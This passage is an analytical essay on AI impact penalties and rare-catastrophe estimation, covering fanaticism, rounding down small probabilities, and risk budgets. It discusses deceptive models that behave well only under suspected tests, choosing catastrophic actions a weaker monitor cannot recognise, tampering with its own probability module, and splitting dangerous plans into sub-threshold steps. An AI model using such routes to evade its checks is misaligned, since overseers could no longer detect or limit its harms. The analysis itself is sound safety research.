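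Accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, so the Center aims only to distinguish a harmless model from a deceptive one, which behaves well only when it detects a possible test. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless model is very unlikely to take one by accident. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its rate of catastrophic actions is much higher, though still tiny. A rough estimate of that rate might be enough to tell the two models apart.

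Experiments have not yet shown whether looking inside the model works better than searching for inputs. Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's comparison, and the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says more advanced sampling methods might have done even better. But Parulekar and Liu's method, which works on a model's activations, beat both versions of importance sampling on the one-layer and four-layer models when they scored unadjusted estimates with a loss that treated errors in both directions about equally. They also describe another 2026 method that can beat sampling on rare events without running any samples, but it works on networks with random weights. The Center had warned that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its risk.

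### Catastrophe detectors

Each of these methods needs a rule for recognising the event. Wu and Hilton only had to check whether a model chose a certain token. Angell and colleagues used other language models to judge whether answers were harmful, but noted that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable model could evade them. For catastrophes, the Center assumed a detector C that checks whether a proposed action would cause large-scale harm. The task is then to estimate the probability that C flags the model's action.

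The Center does not know how to build such a detector. It starts with a weaker, trusted AI that has more time than the stronger AI had, can question it and run experiments, and is told to flag anything it doesn't understand. A small chance of recognising each catastrophe could be enough, because a deceptive AI would still trigger the detector more often than a harmless one. But if the weaker AI has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, a deceptive stronger AI that knows which ones could choose only those and appear harmless.

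A catastrophe detector might also raise false alarms on some harmless actions, just as image classifiers can badly misread pictures with small, deliberate alterations. If a harmless model set off false alarms more often than a deceptive model made a real mistake, the estimate could not distinguish them. The Center hopes to learn to recognise when an action looks harmless only because the AI chose it to look that way. It has given this work lower priority because it thinks it is more likely to fail at the estimation problem.

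### From rare outputs to rare consequences

Even a perfect method for estimating rare outputs would leave the main question about action B open. The chance that an AI causes a catastrophe through a given action is

Pr(it takes the action) × Pr(catastrophe, given the action).

The language-model experiments estimate only the first factor, the probability that the AI chooses B. If the AI does choose B, that factor is 1, and all the uncertainty is in the second factor, the probability that B leads to catastrophe. B might be an ordinary-looking instruction that leads to disaster one time in a thousand because of something about the world. A detector that predicts whether B will cause a catastrophe would be correct 99.9% of the time if it always predicted "no". To flag B, it would already need the probability that the designers want to estimate.

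The experimental methods do not carry over easily to real-world catastrophes. Importance sampling works on a language model because the researchers can calculate the probability of any answer under both the original and the altered model. Designers cannot do the same for chains of events in the world. They could use a simulation, but the estimate would leave out any route to disaster that the simulation lacks.

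A ratio cap also requires the baseline probability, and a cautiously high estimate of it makes the cap looser, even though overestimating an action's risk makes a penalty stricter. Suppose designers have records of 300,000 comparable periods, none with a disaster that killed billions. They can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance per period is below one in 100,000. If they use that upper limit as the baseline, B appears to make the catastrophe only 100 times more probable, and a cap of 100 allows B.

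### The agent as judge of its own penalty

In most of the proposals, the AI itself estimates the second factor. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI calculates R using its own probability module, P′. They asked what would happen if the AI changed P′ by modifying itself. An AI that sincerely aims for low impact should want its future versions to have the same aim, so it should leave P′ alone. Armstrong and Levinstein did not find this argument fully reassuring.

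If the designers define P′ as the output of a particular piece of hardware, the AI can reduce its penalty, R, by altering that hardware. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore wanted an abstract definition of P′ that no physical change could affect. Even then, the AI might be able to reduce the penalty by altering how it processes information before the information reaches P′. They also worried that R is not a utility function, and that agents tend to change any goal that isn't one.

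Naiff and Goel wrote a version of the penalty in which the agent uses its own estimates of how the world changes and what values the chosen variables will take. R then measures the impact the agent expects, which may differ from its actual impact. They assumed that the agent does not tamper with its world model to cheat itself. They compared such tampering to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward.

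An agent can benefit from errors in its world model without tampering with anything. Suppose it considers 1,000 dangerous plans, and its model has an independent 1% chance of missing the danger in each. About ten of them will look safe, and at least one almost certainly will. If one of those also does the task best, the agent will choose it. A model that is right about 99% of individual plans can therefore be wrong about the plan the agent picks. This risk grows as the agent searches more plans.

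### Whether rough estimates are enough

A possible reply is that an estimate can be very inaccurate and still lead to the right choice, because the harms differ by so many orders of magnitude. The Center's argument about deceptive models is similar, and action B is a good test of it. Suppose R is the earth mover's distance, finishing the task is worth 1, and μ is 0.001. If e is the AI's estimate of how much B raises the chance of catastrophe, B's score is about

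1 − 0.001 × 10¹⁰ × e = 1 − 10⁷e.

B is worse than doing nothing whenever e is above 10⁻⁷. The true figure is 10⁻³, so the AI would still reject B if its estimate were up to 10,000 times too low. If A is also available, the AI prefers A to B unless e is below about 10⁻¹⁰, so the estimate could be about ten million times too low without changing that preference. Errors by a factor of four or eleven would not change the AI's choice.

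The reply works against errors of this kind, but not if the AI estimates the probability as zero. An AI that relied on 1,000 simulated trials of B would see no catastrophe 37% of the time and would then accept B. Designers could tell it to use the 95% upper limit instead, which is about 0.003 after 1,000 trials without a catastrophe. That would rule out B, but it would also rule out A, repainting the wall, because 1,000 trials of A would give the same limit. To accept A, the AI would need about 30 million trials without a catastrophe. An AI that understood how paint works could accept A without the trials, but the designers would then be relying on its world model again.

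How wrong the estimate can be also depends on the rule. A chance constraint that allows a 0.05% chance of catastrophe stops B only if the estimate is too low by less than a factor of two. With a limit of one in a million, the constraint would still stop B if the estimate were almost a thousand times too low.

Under any penalty based on expected harm, the margin for error shrinks as the catastrophe gets rarer. If B's chance of killing billions were 10⁻⁹, its expected harm would be 10, only about ten times A's. The AI would then prefer B if it underestimated that chance by slightly more than a factor of ten. Rewording a question changed Phi-4's estimated risk by far more than that.

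## How much weight tiny probabilities should get

Extremely small probabilities can matter a great deal in a penalty based on expected harm. In the wall-and-catastrophe example, the deaths of billions have a harm of 10¹⁰, so raising the chance of those deaths by 10⁻¹⁰ (one in ten billion) adds as much expected harm as repainting a wall. If μ is 1 and the task is worth 1, that rise cancels the task's value. Almost anything an AI does in the outside world might carry a risk of that size through some unforeseen chain of events, so an AI that counted every such risk in full might refuse to do anything.

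A rule based only on the worst possible outcome is even less useful. Doing nothing, action A (repainting the wall) and action B (a 0.1% chance of killing billions) all have the same worst outcome, so a rule that forbids any chance of that outcome forbids all three. If the rule penalises an action only if its worst outcome is worse than the baseline's, it allows all three, including B.

### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

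Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if, for any certain good, it prefers a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater good. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also applies the idea to harm, so that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some greater disaster is worse.

The best-known example is Pascal's mugging. In the version that *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses, a stranger promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for a little money. You almost certainly don't believe the stranger, but if you put no limit on how good an outcome can be, a large enough promise makes paying the better bet.

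An AI with an impact penalty could be tricked in a similar way. Suppose someone tells it that finishing its task will set off a device that kills billions, and the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that this is true. The expected extra harm is 10, so if μ is 1, the AI stops working. Threats meant to make it act would be less effective if the baseline is inaction, because doing nothing already has a penalty of zero, which giving in can't lower.

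Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

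Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts every swap and prefers the last ticket to the first, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. A timid theory rejects at least one swap because it slightly lowers the probability of winning, however much larger the prize. The only other option is to deny that if one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

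The same choice arises for harms. Capping harm makes a penalty timid. If the cap is 10¹⁰, an outcome a trillion times worse than the deaths of billions also counts as 10¹⁰, so the AI would risk the far worse outcome if that made the chance of disaster very slightly smaller. Beckstead and Thomas add that limits on value can make a choice depend on events far away. If disasters in another galaxy had already brought the world's total harm close to the cap, killing billions here would add almost nothing to the total. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, similarly argues that avoiding fanaticism can make a ranking depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

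### The case for rounding down

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century. According to Kosonen, Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested one in two quadrillion. A threshold of one in a million would remove the 10⁻¹⁰ risk from the AI's calculation and leave B's penalty in place.

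Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates two arguments for rounding down tiny probabilities. The first applies even when we know the probabilities exactly. Suppose someone can choose between a certain gain of 990 and a bet that has a 0.1% chance of winning a million and otherwise loses 10. The bet has a slightly higher expected value, but someone who takes it once will almost certainly lose. The bet makes sense for someone who can take it millions of times. This argument is therefore weakest for a system that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, as many AI systems do.

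The second argument, which is the essay's preferred one, is that evidence about remote events is often too coarse to distinguish between tiny probabilities. Similarly, you can't use a ruler marked only in centimetres to tell whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide. The evidence might show only that a probability lies between zero and one in 900 million. Suppose we are deciding whether to build a missile to deflect an asteroid. The missile might have a one-in-a-billion chance of working and a one-in-five-billion chance of terrorists stealing it to steer the asteroid towards Earth. Whether it is worth building depends on tiny differences between numbers that nobody can estimate. If we round them all to zero, a small change in a guess can't reverse the decision.

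But in its essay, Rethink Priorities favours precaution over rounding down when there is only one remote possibility to consider and underestimating it would be far worse than overestimating it. Many decisions about side effects are like this, because an AI that overestimates the danger only leaves a task undone, while underestimating it might kill billions. The argument for rounding down is therefore strongest when doing nothing carries remote risks of its own, as it might for an AI that runs a hospital.

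The simplest version of the rule ignores each outcome whose probability is below the threshold, but a finer description of the world divides the same risk among more outcomes, which can put each of them below it. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a driver with a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident on the way to the shop. The chance of an accident in any particular inch of the journey is far smaller, so the driver could ignore the risk in every inch and leave the seat belt off. Coarse-graining with a long list of variables has the same effect. The thirty coin tosses that weakened the largest-difference penalty would also split B's catastrophe into outcomes with probabilities far below a threshold of one in a million.

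The simple rule can also reward an AI for making a harm worse. The following example adapts one about space programmes in Kosonen's thesis, replacing benefits with harms. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%. One action has a 4% chance of a harm of 2 and a 1% chance of a harm of 5. A second action is the same except that, in a quarter of the cases where the first does a harm of 2, it does a harm of 5 instead. It therefore has a 3% chance of a harm of 2 and a 2% chance of a harm of 5. The rule ignores the harm of 5 for both actions, so it scores the second as less harmful, although the second is never less harmful than the first and is sometimes more harmful.

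Tail discounting, described by Kosonen and by Beckstead and Thomas, avoids these faults. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, except to break ties. It uses the total probability of a given harm or anything worse, so splitting the catastrophe into many less likely outcomes doesn't cause it to be ignored. Tail discounting counts B's catastrophe in full if the threshold is one in a million, but ignores it if the threshold is 1%, for the same reason that a limit on the 99th percentile ignores it.

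### How small risks accumulate

Tail discounting still fails if the AI applies it to one action at a time, because it then misses rare catastrophes as the overlap measures do. With a threshold of 1%, the AI treats B's 0.1% chance of catastrophe as zero. If it takes 1,000 independent actions like B, it ignores every one of those risks, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

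Lowering the threshold only increases the number of actions needed to reach the same total risk. Ten million independent actions, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe, also have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. A million copies of an AI, each taking ten such actions a day, would reach that total in one day. Rounding small risks down to zero also gives an AI a reason to divide its work into small steps. It could split a plan as dangerous as B into a few thousand steps, each with a risk below one in a million, and incur no penalty.

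In Kosonen's example with people instead of machines, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. The chance that the falling bullet hits any particular person is small enough for that person to ignore, so if everyone briefly enjoys the noise, firing looks better for each of them, even though the bullet will probably injure someone.

The expected harms of separate actions add up, so expected harm avoids this problem. A system that takes ten billion independent actions, each with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of killing billions, is more likely than not to kill billions. This is a partial defence of the penalty that seemed excessive at the start.

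The argument assumes that the risks are independent. Kosonen points out that if a vast number of people met Pascal's mugger and all paid, the chance that any of them would get the promised reward would still be tiny, because either the mugger has magical powers or he doesn't. Similarly, if B's 0.1% risk came entirely from doubt about one fact that decided the outcome every time, such as whether a certain chemical is deadly, taking B 1,000 times would still carry a total risk of 0.1%. An AI's risks will often be partly shared and partly independent, since copies of one model may have the same mistaken belief but meet different circumstances.

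### Risk budgets

The natural reply is for designers to limit the total risk from everything the AI ever does to, say, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the risks aren't independent. So if the AI will take 1,000 actions, designers can allow each a risk of one in a million. Taking B once would use up the entire 0.1%.

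Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith, another defender of rounding down, have proposed something similar for people. They would judge similar choices together and stop ignoring the risk once the total is large enough. Kosonen notes that this assumes the person can commit to future choices. An AI must also keep a record of the risks it has already taken. If it recalculates only its future risk each morning, it will leave out the risk it took yesterday, because the catastrophe didn't happen. It could then take another 0.1% risk every day, and after 1,000 days the total risk would again be about 63%.

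A budget also needs an end date or a limit on the number of actions. Without either, the AI could stay within the total by using half of what remains each year, but it would soon be able to do almost nothing. The most efficient way to use a fixed budget is to accept a risk only when the task's value exceeds the risk multiplied by a fixed number. The AI is then multiplying tiny probabilities by a large number again, but the size of the budget determines that number, so designers don't have to say how bad the catastrophe would be.

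A budget set for one AI doesn't limit what many AIs do together. If a million copies share a budget of 0.1% and each takes 1,000 actions, the allowance for each action is 10⁻¹². Designers who started by rounding probabilities below one in a million down to zero would have to track risks a million times smaller.

They would also have to decide whose actions count. Kosonen raises this problem for people who base their choices on what a whole group could achieve, asking whether the group includes children, animals or possible aliens, and how anyone could know how many small risks the others face. An AI developer would have to decide whether to include later models and other companies' systems. An action could be acceptable with ten copies running but forbidden with a million.

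A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's argument, asked why an individual should care about the group's probability, since nobody controls what the others do. That objection has some force for a person deciding whether to fire a gun into the air, but much less for a developer, who controls what every copy does by setting its rule. It becomes stronger again when several developers each release their own systems.

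Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together even if none of them did so alone. They proposed making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but described this as a patch for one problem that did not guarantee there would be no others. Indifference could stop an AI from doing one harmless-looking part of a plan and relying on other AIs for the rest, but it would not stop 1,000 AIs from each taking action B for their own reasons.

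Their paper also uses indifference to produce a large impact on purpose. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each cares only about what would happen if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss and the coordinate it supplied would change very little. In fact both are on, and the laser hits. The design is meant to achieve something useful while keeping either AI from doing harm, but it also shows that restricting each AI separately does not limit what they can do together.

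Designers could also set the budget relative to the baseline, for example by allowing all the AI's actions together to make a catastrophe at most 100 times as likely as it would have been without them. If the baseline chance over the whole period is one in a trillion, the total budget is 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to an expected harm of 1. Unlike a fixed budget, this rule always permits doing nothing, even when the baseline risk is high.

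The budget works only if the baseline leaves out every AI that the budget covers. Suppose each new copy may double the chance of catastrophe compared with a world that already contains the earlier copies. Thirty copies could then raise the chance from one in a trillion to about one in a thousand, and ten more could make it certain. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline leaves out only the individual machine, so designers would have to replace it with a forecast of a world in which none of the copies had ever been switched on. As with a ratio cap, they would also need to know the baseline chance of catastrophe.

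### Tuning the weight of the penalty

Lowering μ from a high value until the AI behaves sensibly can skip the safe range, as Armstrong and Levinstein warned. Designers therefore can't rely on adjusting μ to avoid choosing a threshold or budget.

For example, suppose a cautious plan is worth 0.9 and has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing billions, while a quick plan is worth 1 and has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so. With a penalty on expected harm, the AI chooses the cautious plan when μ is between about 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶. If the designers lower μ from 10 to zero in a million equal steps, the AI does nothing at every value down to and including 10⁻⁵, then chooses the quick plan when the last step takes μ to zero.

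Halving μ each time would avoid this jump, because the safe range spans a factor of about 900. The AI would choose the cautious plan after 21 halvings. The designers would then have to stop, but they might not realize this from the results alone. If they kept halving μ until the AI switched to the quick plan, that plan would finish the task a little better and appear harmless 999 times out of 1,000.

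Armstrong and Levinstein thought the more basic problem was that a safe range may not exist. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, which could affect economic policy, philosophy or the future of AI. The AI might predict some of these effects, which would give any useful action a large penalty. In the example, if publicity alone gave every useful plan a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, no value of μ would make the AI choose a safe and useful plan.

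Rounding down could restore a safe range if the risks from publicity were below the threshold and their total stayed small. But μ would have no effect on any risk that was rounded down to zero. With a threshold of one in a million, a plan with a nine-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe has an expected harm of 9,000 and gets no penalty for it, however high the designers set μ.

### When expected harm is infinite

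So far, the worst outcome has had a harm of 10¹⁰. If harm has no upper limit, its average can be infinite even though every possible outcome is finite. The classic case is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands on heads and the prize doubles with each flip. Similarly, suppose an accident kills 2ⁿ people with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible death tolls adds one death to the average, so the average is infinite.

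A penalty on expected harm can't deal with this, because any action that might cause such an accident gets an infinite penalty, whether the chance is 50% or one in a trillion. If the baseline's expected harm is also infinite, the difference between the two is undefined. Conditional value at risk (the average over the worst outcomes) is infinite too, and a ratio cap guarantees only an infinite upper bound on expected harm.

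*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, describes a fire insurer whose claims follow a power law and concludes that its expected loss is infinite. That requires the chance of a claim above x to fall no faster than 1/x. But in the post's example, a $5 million month comes about once a year and a $25 million month about once a decade. If those figures describe how often claims reach each size, claims five times as large are about ten times as rare, so the chance falls faster than 1/x. If that pattern continued, the expected loss would be finite.

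Commenters on the post made a simpler objection, that an insurer can't lose more than the total of its policies. The number of living people an accident can kill is also limited. If the accident above can kill at most 2³³ people, or about 8.6 billion, its expected death toll falls from infinity to 34.

A limit makes the average finite, but the average may then depend heavily on the limit. Suppose the chance of a harm above x is 1/√x. With a maximum harm of 10¹⁰, the expected harm is about 200,000. The maximum could be far higher if it includes people who would otherwise have lived in the future. *Summary* reports Kosonen's calculation that 140,000 trillion people would live over the next billion years if the population stayed at 11 billion. With a maximum of 10¹⁷, the expected harm would be about 600 million, and a rise of 10⁻¹⁷ in the chance of the worst outcome would add as much to the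 expected harm as repainting a wall.

A budget on the probability of catastrophe avoids the problem of infinite average harm because, like a chance constraint, it doesn't depend on how far the harm exceeds the threshold.
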